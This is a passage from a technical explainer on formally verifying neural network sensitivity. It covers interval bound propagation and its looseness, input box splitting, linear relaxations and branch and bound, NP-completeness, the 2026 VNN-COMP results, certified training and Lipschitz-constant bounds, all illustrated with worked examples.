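For the neuron y = 3x₁ − 4x₂ and δ = 0.1, this gives the 0.7 found earlier. A program can sum the absolute weights once and store the totals, so calculating the bound takes little more work than running the network.

The second step checks only the two ends of the range, so it requires a monotonic activation function, one that never decreases as its input grows. ReLU, tanh and the logistic function are monotonic, but GELU, which is common in transformers, is not. If the weighted sum is nominally −3 and can range from −6 to 0, GELU is almost 0 at the nominal value and both ends but dips to −0.17 in between.

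For a single layer, the result is exact because each neuron can reach its highest or lowest sum under an allowed disturbance. Different neurons may need different disturbances, but the infinity norm counts only the neuron whose output changes most.

### From one layer to several

With a second layer, the algorithm can overestimate the maximum deviation, as it does for the small network with h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 0.5x₂), h₂ = ReLU(−0.5x₁ + x₂) and y = ReLU(h₁ − h₂). At the nominal input (0.5, 0.5) with δ = 0.1, the absolute weights of each hidden neuron add up to 1.5, so each weighted sum can move by 0.15. That puts h₁ between 0.6 and 0.9, and h₂ between 0.1 and 0.4. The largest deviation, 0.15, becomes the disturbance bound for the output neuron. Its weights are 1 and −1, so the algorithm returns 0.15 × 2 = 0.3, while the true maximum is 0.2.

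The algorithm allows h₁ to rise by 0.15 while h₂ falls by 0.15. No single disturbance can cause both changes, because h₁ rises that far only if both inputs rise by 0.1, and h₂ falls that far only if x₁ rises and x₂ falls.

The algorithm can overestimate the maximum sensitivity but never underestimate it. The deviations of the hidden neurons stay within the bound passed to the next layer, so the next calculation covers every combination that can occur, along with some that can't. Xiang and colleagues write the final result as equal to the network's maximum sensitivity, but for more than one layer it is only an upper bound, which is enough for their safety proofs.

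### A shared radius and lost dependence

The bound is loose for two reasons, which are easy to tell apart in a network whose output is always zero:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x)

A separate hidden neuron computes each of the two terms. With a nominal input of 0 and δ = 0.1, each hidden neuron outputs 0 at the nominal input and at most 0.1 under a disturbance, so the largest deviation in the layer is 0.1. The output neuron has weights 1 and −1, and the algorithm returns 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, but the true maximum is 0 because the two hidden neurons' contributions always cancel.

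Half of this error comes from the shared radius. The algorithm uses one radius, 0.1, for the whole hidden layer and applies it in both directions around the nominal outputs. It therefore allows for a hidden output of −0.1, which ReLU cannot produce. If we instead track each neuron's lowest and highest values separately, both hidden outputs lie between 0 and 0.1, their difference lies between −0.1 and 0.1, and the bound drops to 0.1.

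The rest of the error comes from treating the neurons as independent. Both receive the same x, so their outputs are always equal, but separate intervals allow one to be 0.1 while the other is 0. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) illustrates this "dependency problem" with a simpler case. If x lies between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic places x − x between −1 and 1. Derivatives have the same problem. For a network that always outputs 0, the chain rule allows any slope from −1 to 1 at x = 0.

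Keeping an interval for each neuron is called interval bound propagation. To find a neuron's lowest weighted sum, the method uses the lower end of each input with a positive weight and the upper end of each input with a negative weight. The highest sum uses the opposite ends. The activation function then converts both sums into the ends of the neuron's output interval. *Specification-Guided Safety Verification for Feedforward Neural Networks* (Xiang, Tran and Johnson, 2018) adopts this version, but its layer formulas leave out the activation function. *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems* (Xiang, Tran and colleagues, 2020) includes it.

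*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a survey that calls the 2017 method MaxSens, also describes an intermediate version that gives each neuron its own radius but still centres the interval on the nominal output. This would not help in the two-ReLU example, because both radii are 0.1 and the improvement comes from dropping the centring.

Separate radii matter when some neurons in a layer are much more sensitive than others. Suppose two linear hidden neurons compute 10x and 0.1x, and the output is 0.1h₁ + 10h₂, which equals 2x. With δ = 0.1, the hidden deviations are 1 and 0.01, and the true maximum is 0.2. Separate radii give exactly 0.2. A shared radius treats both deviations as 1 and gives 10.1, about 50 times the true maximum, but the program stores only one number per layer.

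The first test network of Xiang and colleagues has two inputs, five tanh neurons and two linear outputs, with random weights that they print in full. The table compares the bounds for this network and the earlier examples, all with δ = 0.1:

| Network | Nominal input | True maximum | Separate intervals | 2017 algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Small ReLU network | (0, 0) | 0.125 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
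| Small ReLU network | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Five tanh neurons | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.72 |

In the tanh network, the largest deviations of the five hidden neurons range from 0.05 to 0.16, but the 2017 algorithm uses 0.16 for all of them.

Computing a separate interval for each neuron gives exact bounds if no weight is negative. Every neuron then reaches its highest value under the same disturbance, the one that raises all the inputs by δ, so the calculation only combines values that can occur together. But nearly all trained networks have some negative weights.

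### Growth of the error with depth

Each layer's calculation starts from the previous layer's overestimate, so the errors multiply. Consider a layer of two linear neurons that rotates its input by 45 degrees:

h₁ = 0.707x₁ − 0.707x₂, h₂ = 0.707x₁ + 0.707x₂

Eight of these layers rotate the input by 360 degrees, so the network's output is identical to its input and its maximum sensitivity is δ. But the absolute values of each neuron's weights add up to 1.414, so the algorithm multiplies the radius by 1.414 at every layer and returns 16δ. With 80 layers, the output is still identical to the input, but the algorithm returns about a trillion times δ. Using a separate interval for each neuron gives the same result, because both neurons always have the same radius.

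The allowed inputs form a square. Once rotated, the square no longer fits inside an upright square of the same size, so the algorithm encloses it in a larger one at each layer. This is called the wrapping effect. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) proves that layer-by-layer intervals can grow exponentially with depth even when the true range does not grow.

This also happens in networks that are not specially built. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) shows that in linear networks with random Gaussian weights, as they might be before training, the ratio of the expected width of the true output range to that of the calculated range falls exponentially with depth.

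Interval propagation is still used because it is fast. In the survey's test on a digit classifier with ten hidden layers of 20 neurons, it took about 0.1 milliseconds. It gave the loosest bounds of the methods compared, but the methods with the tightest bounds took more than 20 seconds. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) uses interval bounds, citing their popularity. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) describes the dependency problem as a fundamental issue for bound propagation in general, including the tighter, slower methods that track some of the dependence between neurons.

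### Covering the input set with boxes

The error can also be reduced without changing the algorithm, by applying it to smaller sets of inputs. In their 2018 paper on specification-guided verification, Xiang and colleagues prove a limit on the excess width, which is the width of the calculated output interval minus the width of the true output range:

excess width ≤ ξᴸ × ‖W₁‖ × … × ‖W_L‖ × (width of the input interval)

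L is the number of layers and ξ is the steepest slope of the activation function. With the infinity norm, ‖W‖ is the largest sum of absolute weights of any neuron in the layer. For a given network, only the last factor can change, and halving the width of the input interval halves the limit.

The 2017 method therefore covers the input set with small boxes. For each box, it runs the network at the centre and uses the layer-by-layer algorithm to bound how far the output can move as the input varies within the box. This gives an output box, centred on the network's output at that point, that contains every output the input box can produce. Every allowed input is in some input box, so the union of the output boxes contains the output reachable set. If the input boxes instead cover only the inputs within δ of a nominal input x, the distance from F(x) to the farthest point of the union is an upper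 bound on the maximum sensitivity at x.

For the two-ReLU network, 20 boxes of radius 0.005 cover the inputs from −0.1 to 0.1. In the ten boxes with negative inputs, both neurons are off and the bound is 0. In the other ten, each hidden output can move by 0.005, so the bound is 0.01, compared with 0.2 for a single box. More boxes can make the bound as small as desired, but no finite number brings it to 0. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) proves that repeated splitting reaches any desired precision in a finite number of steps if the network has a finite Lipschitz constant. Different computers can check different boxes at the same time.

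Xiang and colleagues tried four box sizes on the tanh network, with each input between 0 and 1:

| Radius | Boxes | Computation time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25 | 0.044 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 0.053 |
| 0.025 | 400 | 0.086 |
| 0.0125 | 1,600 | 0.251 |

The estimated reachable set became tighter at each step. In a check on the largest boxes, the network's outputs for 10,000 random inputs all fell inside the estimated set.

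With two inputs, halving the radius multiplies the number of boxes by 4. With n inputs, it multiplies the number by 2ⁿ. An input set whose sides have length 1 needs

⌈1/(2r)⌉ⁿ

boxes of radius r, where the brackets mean rounding up. (Xiang and colleagues attach this formula to the set ‖x‖ ≤ 1, but its sides have length 2, so it needs ⌈1/r⌉ⁿ boxes.) At a radius of 0.1, 2 inputs need 25 boxes, 10 inputs need almost 10 million, and the 784 pixels of a small greyscale image need about 10⁵⁴⁸.

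### The robotic arm

Xiang and colleagues used the method to verify a network that predicts the position of the end of a two-jointed robotic arm from its joint angles. The network has two inputs, five tanh neurons and two linear outputs, which are the x and y coordinates of the arm's end. Its training data came only from the normal working zone, where both angles are between 75 and 105 degrees. The arm occasionally moves into a buffering zone, which extends the range to between 60 and 120 degrees. The safety requirement was that x stay between −14 and 3, and y between 1 and 17, for all angles in both zones.

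Their verification program returns "unsafe" if the centre of some box is an allowed input whose output breaks the requirement, "safe" if the whole estimated reachable set meets the requirement, and "uncertain" otherwise. "Unsafe" and "safe" are always correct, but "uncertain" may mean only that the boxes are too large. In an earlier test on the random tanh network, the result was "uncertain" with 15 boxes and "safe" with 60 smaller ones.

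For the arm, the program returned "uncertain" at a radius of 0.05 radians, or about 3 degrees. Xiang and colleagues then ran the network on 5,000 random pairs of angles and found no unsafe output, but they point out that no finite number of runs could have proved the network safe. When they reduced the radius to 0.02, the program returned "safe".

The smaller radius requires 729 boxes, so the proof took fewer runs of the network than the inconclusive random test. Each run in the proof is also more informative because it comes with a bound on the outputs for every other input in its box.

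The proof covers only the coordinates the network predicts. If those predictions are wrong in the buffering zone, the real arm could still leave the safe region.

### Splitting only the boxes that matter

A uniform grid uses small boxes even where large ones would do. The program in Xiang and colleagues' 2018 paper on specification-guided verification starts with one box that covers all the inputs. If the calculated outputs of a box are all safe, the program discards the box. If not, it cuts the box in half and checks each half. It stops when no boxes are left, which proves the network safe, or when a box it can't prove safe is narrower than a chosen tolerance.

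This proved the robotic arm's network safe in 0.27 seconds, using 15 boxes instead of 729. For a random network with two inputs and five hidden layers of ten neurons, it needed 4,095 boxes and 21 seconds, compared with 111,556 boxes and 294 seconds for the 2017 method. Some of the reduction may come from the separate intervals, which the 2017 method did not use.

In 2020, Xiang and colleagues adapted the idea to estimate the range of outputs when there is no safety requirement to guide the splitting. They first ran the arm's network on 1,000 inputs and drew a rectangle around the outputs. If the calculated outputs of a box lie inside that rectangle, the box cannot extend the range, so they did not split it. They obtained the same range as with a uniform grid, with x between −12.03 and 1.12 and y between 2.84 and 14.89. Their method needed 397 boxes and 0.14 seconds, while the uniform grid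 needed 16,384 boxes and 4.43 seconds. They then applied the method to networks in feedback control systems.

Adaptive splitting makes larger networks manageable if only a few inputs vary, but the exponential growth remains. The 2018 paper includes a digit classifier with 400 inputs and one hidden layer of 25 neurons. Xiang and colleagues allowed each pixel in a 3 by 3 patch in the top left corner to change by up to 0.5, and proved for all 5,000 images in their data set that no such change alters the predicted digit. With a 4 by 4 patch, they found a disturbance that made the network classify a 2 as a 1. If all 400 pixels could vary, cutting each pixel's range in half once would produce about 10¹²⁰ boxes.

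Depth can prevent MaxSens from proving a true property, even when the network has few inputs. The survey tested MaxSens on a prototype network for avoiding aircraft collisions, which has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. Three of the inputs were held fixed. The property to prove was that the network reports no conflict when the other aircraft is far away. MaxSens finished in 0.44 seconds without proving it, while Reluplex, a sound and complete method, proved it in 49 minutes.

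The survey's program reported this result as "violated", although the property holds. *Vertex-based reachability analysis for verifying ReLU deep neural networks* (2023) notes that MaxSens is sound but not complete. The three-answer program of 2017 would have returned "uncertain", and smaller boxes might have proved the property.

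## Tighter bounds and exact computation

Interval propagation gives loose bounds because it ignores how each neuron depends on the input. The leading verification tools instead bound each neuron with linear functions of the input, and split the problem into cases when those bounds are still too loose. Given enough time, they can calculate the maximum sensitivity of a ReLU network to any precision.

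### Maximum sensitivity from yes-or-no questions

Most verification tools answer yes-or-no questions about a set of inputs. Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks*, write such a question as an optimization problem. They choose a function J of the output that is positive when the output breaks the requirement. The network is safe if the supremum of J over the allowed inputs is at most 0. To ask whether a single output can deviate by more than t, one can use

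J = |F(x + Δx) − F(x)| − t

The nominal output F(x) is a known number, so checking whether a disturbance can change the output by more than t takes two linear conditions, one for an output above F(x) + t and one for an output below F(x) − t. A network with K outputs needs 2K conditions under the infinity norm. The Euclidean norm of the output change is not linear, so it requires a tool that accepts nonlinear conditions.

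Given enough time, a sound and complete tool returns either a proof that no allowed disturbance meets any of the conditions or a counterexample, a disturbance that meets at least one. Bisection uses these answers to narrow the bounds on the maximum deviation. It starts with a lower bound from any tested disturbance and an upper bound from interval propagation, then runs the tool with t halfway between them. A proof makes t the new upper bound, while a counterexample makes its own deviation, which is larger than t, the new lower bound. Each answer at least halves the gap, so ten answers shrink it by a factor of at least 1,000.

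For the small network y = ReLU(h₁ − h₂) at (0, 0) with δ = 0.1, the lower and upper bounds on the maximum output change start at 0.1 and 0.15. At t = 0.125, the tool returns a proof that no allowed disturbance changes the output by more than 0.125. At t = 0.1125, it may return the disturbance (0.1, 0.05), which changes the output by 0.125. The two bounds are then equal, so the maximum is 0.125.

If the tool runs out of time on a question, both bounds are still valid. This tends to happen late in the bisection, because the hard questions are those with t just above the maximum. When t is far above the maximum, a loose bound is enough for a proof, and when it is far below, counterexamples are usually easy to find. Brau and colleagues describe a similar bisection on the size of the disturbance, which gives the distance to the decision boundary.

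### Enclosing a ReLU between two lines

Suppose a neuron's weighted sum z can range from l to u. If l is at least 0, the ReLU returns z throughout the range, and if u is at most 0, it returns 0 throughout. In both cases the neuron is stable, meaning that it acts as a linear function on the allowed inputs. If l is negative and u is positive, the neuron is unstable, and its graph has a kink inside the range. A linear relaxation encloses that graph between two straight lines:

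a·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph. The lower line passes through the kink, and its slope a can be any number from 0 to 1.

An upper bound on the output can be found by working backward from the last layer. Replacing each neuron by its upper line if its weight is positive, or its lower line if its weight is negative, leaves a linear expression in the weighted sums, which are linear in the previous layer's outputs. Repeating this step back to the first layer gives a linear function of the inputs that is never below the true output. Its maximum over the allowed disturbances follows from the absolute values of its coefficients, as for a single neuron.

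In the network y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), with x between −0.1 and 0.1, the upper line is x/2 + 0.05. With a slope of 1/2, the lower line is x/2. Therefore

y ≤ (x/2 + 0.05) − x/2 = 0.05

and by the same argument y is at least −0.05. The bound of 0.05 is half the 0.1 from separate intervals and a quarter of the 0.2 from the 2017 algorithm. It is tighter because both neurons are written in terms of the same x, and most of their contributions cancel.

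The slope has to be chosen well. In this example, a slope of 0 or 1 gives a bound of 0.1, no better than with intervals. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, which improves the slopes by gradient steps. The α in its name refers to these adjustable slopes. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so the tool can stop adjusting at any time.

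For the small network at (0, 0), with slope a for the lower line of h₂, the relaxation gives

h₁ − h₂ ≤ (0.5 + 0.5a)x₁ + (0.25 − a)x₂ + 0.075

Raising a from 0 to 1/4 lowers the bound on y from 0.15 to 0.1375. In the earlier example, where a change above 0.14 would be dangerous, adjusting this one slope is enough to prove the network safe.

Smooth activation functions such as tanh can also be enclosed between lines. For networks with these activations, Sharifi and Fazlyab instead use the gradient of the whole network at the centre of the input region and add a bound on how much the curvature can contribute. The curvature term shrinks with the square of the region's radius, so the method works best on small regions.

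### Branch and bound

For a ReLU network, the relaxation is inexact only at unstable neurons, and splitting the problem into cases can make those neurons stable. In the two-ReLU network, splitting the input range at 0 is enough. Both neurons return x when x ≥ 0, and both return 0 when x < 0. The output is 0 in both cases, so the maximum sensitivity is exactly 0. Interval propagation with 20 boxes only reduced the bound to 0.01.

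Branch and bound applies this idea repeatedly. Like the adaptive box method of Xiang and colleagues, it discards every case whose bound is low enough and splits the others again, until no cases are left or it finds a counterexample.

In the small network at (0, 0), a single split on whether h₁ is on or off gives the exact maximum, 0.125. If h₁ is off, the output neuron receives −h₂, which is never positive, so y is 0. If h₁ is on, it equals x₁ + 0.5x₂, and a lower bound on h₂ with slope 1/2 gives h₁ − h₂ ≤ 1.25x₁, which is at most 0.125.

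A tool can split the inputs, as the box method does, or the neurons. Splitting inputs suits networks with few inputs. For images, most tools split unstable neurons into on and off cases. With k unstable neurons there are at most 2ᵏ cases, so the process always ends for a ReLU network, but 50 unstable neurons could produce about 10¹⁵ cases. Smooth activation functions never become exactly linear, so for them the bounds generally approach the maximum without reaching it.

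Splitting neurons creates a complication. The condition that a neuron is on is an inequality involving many inputs, and the formula for the maximum over a box does not take it into account. Suppose a tool has fixed only the first neuron of the two-ReLU network as on. Its lower bound on the output is then

y ≥ x − (x/2 + 0.05) = x/2 − 0.05

Over the whole interval the minimum is −0.1, at x = −0.1, but this case only includes x ≥ 0. Subtracting βx for any β ≥ 0 therefore cannot raise the right-hand side, so the bound remains valid. With β = 1/2 the x terms cancel and the bound improves to −0.05. α,β-CROWN optimizes one such multiplier for every split neuron, along with the slopes. It also adds cutting planes, which are inequalities that exclude some of the impossible combinations the relaxation still allows.

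### One binary variable per neuron

Another exact method hands the whole network to a general-purpose solver as a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. An unstable neuron with output h needs one binary variable s, which is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·s, h ≤ z − l(1 − s)

The second and fourth conditions force h to equal z when s = 1, and the first and third force h to be 0 when s = 0. Stable neurons need no binary variable. The solver can maximize the output deviation without bisection. If it stops early, it still returns an upper bound and the best disturbance found.

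The solver also uses branch and bound. It first lets s take any value between 0 and 1. The four conditions then allow every h up to u(z − l)/(u − l), which is the upper line of the relaxation. Tight bounds l and u therefore greatly reduce the solver's work. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN computes them with its optimized relaxation before it calls the solver.

Cheng and colleagues (2017) were among the first to use mixed-integer programs to bound the outputs of trained networks. Dutta and colleagues (2017) computed output ranges by alternating between a local search and a mixed-integer program. The search finds a local maximum of the output, and the program then either finds an input with a higher output or proves that no input exceeds that maximum by more than a chosen tolerance.

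### What NP-completeness implies

Katz and colleagues, who developed Reluplex, proved in 2017 that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Nobody knows a fast general method for any NP-complete problem, and a fast method for one would give a fast method for all.

Turning a logic puzzle into a network shows why. In the 3-SAT problem, the task is to make every clause in a list true at once, where each clause has a form like "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the neuron ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃) outputs 1 if this clause is false and 0 if it is true. A network that has one such neuron per clause and subtracts all their outputs from 1 outputs 1 only if every clause is true.

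A network's inputs can also lie between 0 and 1, so a second output has to detect such values. It sums x − ReLU(2x − 1) over all the inputs, an expression that is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0. A verifier that could always determine quickly whether such an input exists would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

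The theorem covers the worst case as networks grow, so a particular network may still be easy. For example, in a network with two inputs and one hidden layer of 100 neurons, each neuron switches on or off along a line, and 100 lines divide the input plane into at most 5,051 regions. The network is linear in each region, so a program can check every region instead of all 2¹⁰⁰ conceivable on-off patterns.

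Networks built from logic puzzles can be easy to verify. Edoardo Manino encoded 100 random 3-SAT formulas, with up to 100 variables each, as a benchmark for the verification competition, and Ladner and colleagues report that four tools solved all of them. The 186 standard questions about the ACAS Xu aircraft collision-avoidance networks originally took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all of them within the limit of 116 seconds.

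### The 2026 verification competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has run every year since 2020. Each question specifies a network, a set of inputs, a property and a time limit. The 2026 main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 questions in total, and the organizers ran 13 tools on rented cloud computers of equal cost.

α,β-CROWN came first, as it had in 2025. It solved 3,164 questions, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, solved 92%. PyRAT solved 79% and NeuralSAT 78%. These are some of the results for α,β-CROWN:

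| Benchmark | Varying inputs | Parameters | Time limit | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 13,000 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| safeNLP, sentence classification | 30 | 4,000 | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| CIFAR-100, photographs | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet, photographs | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 100 s | 177 of 200 |
| VGGNet16, photographs | up to 150,528 | 138 million | 20 min on average | 18 of 18 |
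| ViT, vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |

The overall 94% depends on the mix of questions. Almost a third come from safeNLP, whose networks are tiny, and without those questions the share falls to 91%. The CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ViT benchmarks leave out questions that a simple relaxation could already answer, which lowers the share.

The number of parameters is a poor predictor of difficulty. VGGNet16 is about 1,800 times as large as the bigger transformer, but α,β-CROWN solved all its questions. Some let only one pixel vary, which leaves most of the network's neurons with narrow ranges. Most took less than half a minute, while three took 17 to 18 minutes each. Another benchmark has networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and α,β-CROWN solved all 32 of its questions.

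SuperSimple, an entry that doesn't use branch and bound, gives a rough idea of how much that technique contributes. It searches for a counterexample, then tries a linear relaxation with optimized slopes, and stops if neither works. It proved 54 properties on ACAS Xu, compared with 139 for α,β-CROWN, and 161 on safeNLP, compared with 418. On a malware classification benchmark it proved 120, one fewer than α,β-CROWN, so branch and bound was hardly needed there.

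These results are somewhat optimistic for maximum sensitivity. Each question has a fixed threshold, whereas bisection requires answering several questions for each nominal input, the last few with thresholds close to the true maximum.

### Wrong answers

Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for an incorrect one. The organizers counted at least one answer as incorrect for eight of the 13 tools: Agate (955), NeuralSAT (94), nnenum (58), SuperSimple (14), ACT (10), SobolBox (2), CORA (1), and α,β-CROWN (1). Vibecheck and PyRAT had none counted as incorrect.

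These numbers combine false proofs with missing or invalid counterexamples, so they do not measure how often the tools were unsound. Agate's developer attributes its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that processes them. α,β-CROWN's one error was on a question for which no tool produced a valid counterexample, so the error cannot have been a proof that another tool's counterexample refuted. SobolBox is unsound by design. It estimates the range of outputs by sampling and optimization, and may report that a property holds without having proved it. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) lists 55 incorrect results for SobolBox.

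False proofs can go unnoticed. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, but the organizers can only refute a proof if some tool finds a counterexample to the same property. *SoundnessBench* (2024) addresses this with 26 networks trained to make errors at chosen inputs that are hard for ordinary searches to find. The networks contain 206 of these planted counterexamples in total, so a tool that claims to prove one of the networks safe must be wrong.

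The 2026 competition included 60 questions inspired by this work. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 45 of them, Vibecheck for 39, and PyRAT for 7. NeuralSAT gave eight incorrect answers, all on questions where another tool had found a valid counterexample.

In 2025 the organizers discovered that, because of rounding, the same counterexample could violate a property on one computer and satisfy it on another. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample must lie exactly within the allowed inputs. If its output misses the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still earns points, but the counterexample cannot overturn another tool's proof. In the longer term, the organizers want tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

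### Transformers

Transformers are harder to verify than ReLU networks because they multiply computed values together and apply softmax inside the network. Several tools accept them, but the competition's ViT benchmark contains only two very small networks, with two or three layers, three attention heads (the units that relate image patches to one another) and at most 76,000 parameters. ViT-Large, which Zhang and colleagues tested with random noise and searches, has about 4,000 times as many. The benchmark networks also use batch normalization instead of the standard layer normalization, and they classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The disturbance bound is 1/255, an eighth of the usual bound for that data set.

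Even so, α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of the 200 properties and Vibecheck 111. ACT reported proofs of all 200, taking 0.8 to 1.5 seconds each. For many of these properties, no other tool reported a proof. The benchmark's creators had removed nearly all the properties with counterexamples that a search could find, and they warn that it may not reveal unsound tools. ACT also had ten incorrect results on other benchmarks. Its 200 proofs therefore need independent checking before anyone relies on them.

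In the safeNLP benchmark, the proofs cover only a small ReLU classifier, not the language model that turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The classifier takes as input a compressed version of that list with 30 entries. The property to prove is that every point in a box around several rewordings of a sentence gets the same label. A new rewording could fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply.

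### Training networks that are easy to verify

Two networks that compute the same function can differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. Replacing ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) with ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x + 1) keeps the output at 0 for every x, but for x between −0.1 and 0.1 both weighted sums now stay between 0.9 and 1.1. Both neurons are therefore stable, and carrying the linear expressions back to the input gives exactly 0 without splitting.

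Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen's ReluSplitter does the reverse, turning stable neurons into unstable ones without changing the network's function. For instance, it can replace a stable neuron that returns x + 1 with ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) + 1, which contains two unstable neurons. On the competition's ReluSplitter benchmark, which mixes original and altered networks, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 questions, but PyRAT solved 78%.

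Certified training makes networks easier to verify by including the calculated bounds in the training objective. It uses interval propagation to find a lower bound on the correct class's score and upper bounds on the other scores, then minimizes the loss computed from these bounds. This loss is an upper bound on the worst loss that any allowed disturbance can cause, so training does not have to search for a harmful disturbance, as adversarial training does. Reducing the loss requires shrinking the intervals, which favours smaller weights and stable neurons. The relaxation is then nearly exact and leaves few neurons to split.

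The drawback is that the objective also penalizes harmless parts of the network. In y = v·ReLU(x) − v·ReLU(x), the output is 0 for every v, but separate intervals give a bound of 0.1v when v is positive. Training on that bound pushes v towards 0, although the network is already completely insensitive. In larger networks, this pressure removes weights that would have been useful for classification. Many methods therefore combine the two losses:

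loss = (1 − w) × adversarial loss + w × interval loss

A larger w makes the network easier to verify but usually less accurate. Konstantin Kaulen trained six convolutional networks with a method of this kind and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and that the tool proves no allowed disturbance can push into another class.

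| Data set and bound | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

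The tool reached a decision for 95% of the 60,000 images. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, it left so few undecided that the first network's true robust accuracy must be between 35.5% and 36.8%. At the same bound, the adversarially trained ResNet-18 in PRBench was far more accurate on clean images, but AutoAttack gave only an upper limit of 46% on its robust accuracy.

At 2/255, the wide CIFAR-10 network has a lower certified accuracy than the standard one (60.3% versus 66.0%), but it may be more robust. If all the undecided images were robust, the wide network's robust accuracy would be 74.6% and the standard one's would be 72.6%. A designer who needs a proof for as many images as possible would choose the standard network, despite its lower clean accuracy.

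## Bounds from the Lipschitz constant

An engineer can calculate a network's Lipschitz constant once and then apply it to any input and any disturbance bound, whereas a verification tool has to be rerun for every nominal input. The bounds the constant gives are often loose, so researchers have looked for better ways to calculate it, and for ways to train networks whose constant is small and known in advance.

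### Slope times distance

If L is the Lipschitz constant over a region containing every input within δ of x, the maximum sensitivity at x is at most Lδ, because the output changes by at most L times the change in input.

For a smooth network on a convex region, L equals the largest norm of the Jacobian J in that region. Along the straight line from x to x + Δx, the output change is the sum of many small changes:

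F(x + Δx) − F(x) = ∫₀¹ J(x + tΔx) Δx dt

The norm of the integral is at most ‖Δx‖ times the largest Jacobian norm on the line segment. A convex region that contains both endpoints contains the whole segment, so the largest Jacobian norm in the region also gives a valid bound.

The average norm over the region does not give such a bound, because the line may run through the steepest part. The earlier example network outputs L times its smallest input when all d inputs are positive, and 0 otherwise. Around the nominal input 0, its Jacobian norm is L for a fraction 1/2ᵈ of the disturbances and 0 for the rest, so the average is L/2ᵈ. With ten inputs, multiplying this average by δ gives less than a thousandth of the true maximum, Lδ.

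How loose the bound Lδ is depends on the region over which L is computed. A tanh neuron with weight 1 has a global constant of 1, its slope at 0. At the nominal input 3 the neuron is saturated, so a disturbance of up to 0.1 changes its output by at most 0.0011, but the global constant gives a bound of 0.1. The local constant over inputs from 2.9 to 3.1 is 0.012, which gives a nearly exact bound of 0.0012. If δ is 3, however, the region includes 0, so the local constant is 1 and the bound is 3, while the true maximum change in output is 0.995.

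Most methods for calculating L use the Euclidean norm. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so a disturbance of 8/255 in every value has a Euclidean size of 1.74. A Euclidean constant can therefore give a poor bound for the infinity-norm disturbances that most verification benchmarks use, even if it gives a good one for Euclidean disturbances.

### Multiplying the layers

When one function feeds into another, the constant of the combination is at most the product of their constants. In the Euclidean norm, the constant of a weight matrix W is its spectral norm ‖W‖, the most it can stretch any vector. ReLU and tanh have constant 1, and biases cancel when one output is subtracted from another. For a network with K layers of weights,

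L ≤ ‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖ × … × ‖W_K‖

The network y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) always outputs 0, so its true Lipschitz constant is 0, but multiplying the norms of its layers gives a bound of 2. In the Euclidean norm, the first layer turns a change of 1 into the vector (1, 1), which has length √2, and the second layer, with weights 1 and −1, also has norm √2. In the infinity norm, the layers have norms 1 and 2, so the product is again 2. At δ = 0.1, this bounds the output change by 0.2, the same value that the 2017 layer-by-layer algorithm returned.

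The product is exact if the direction that one layer stretches most is also the one that the next layer stretches most, and the neurons between them are active. This happens in the small network y = ReLU(h₁ − h₂). Its first layer stretches every direction by 1.118, the second has norm 1.414, and their product, 1.58, is the true Euclidean constant. In the infinity norm, however, the product is 3 and the true constant is 2.

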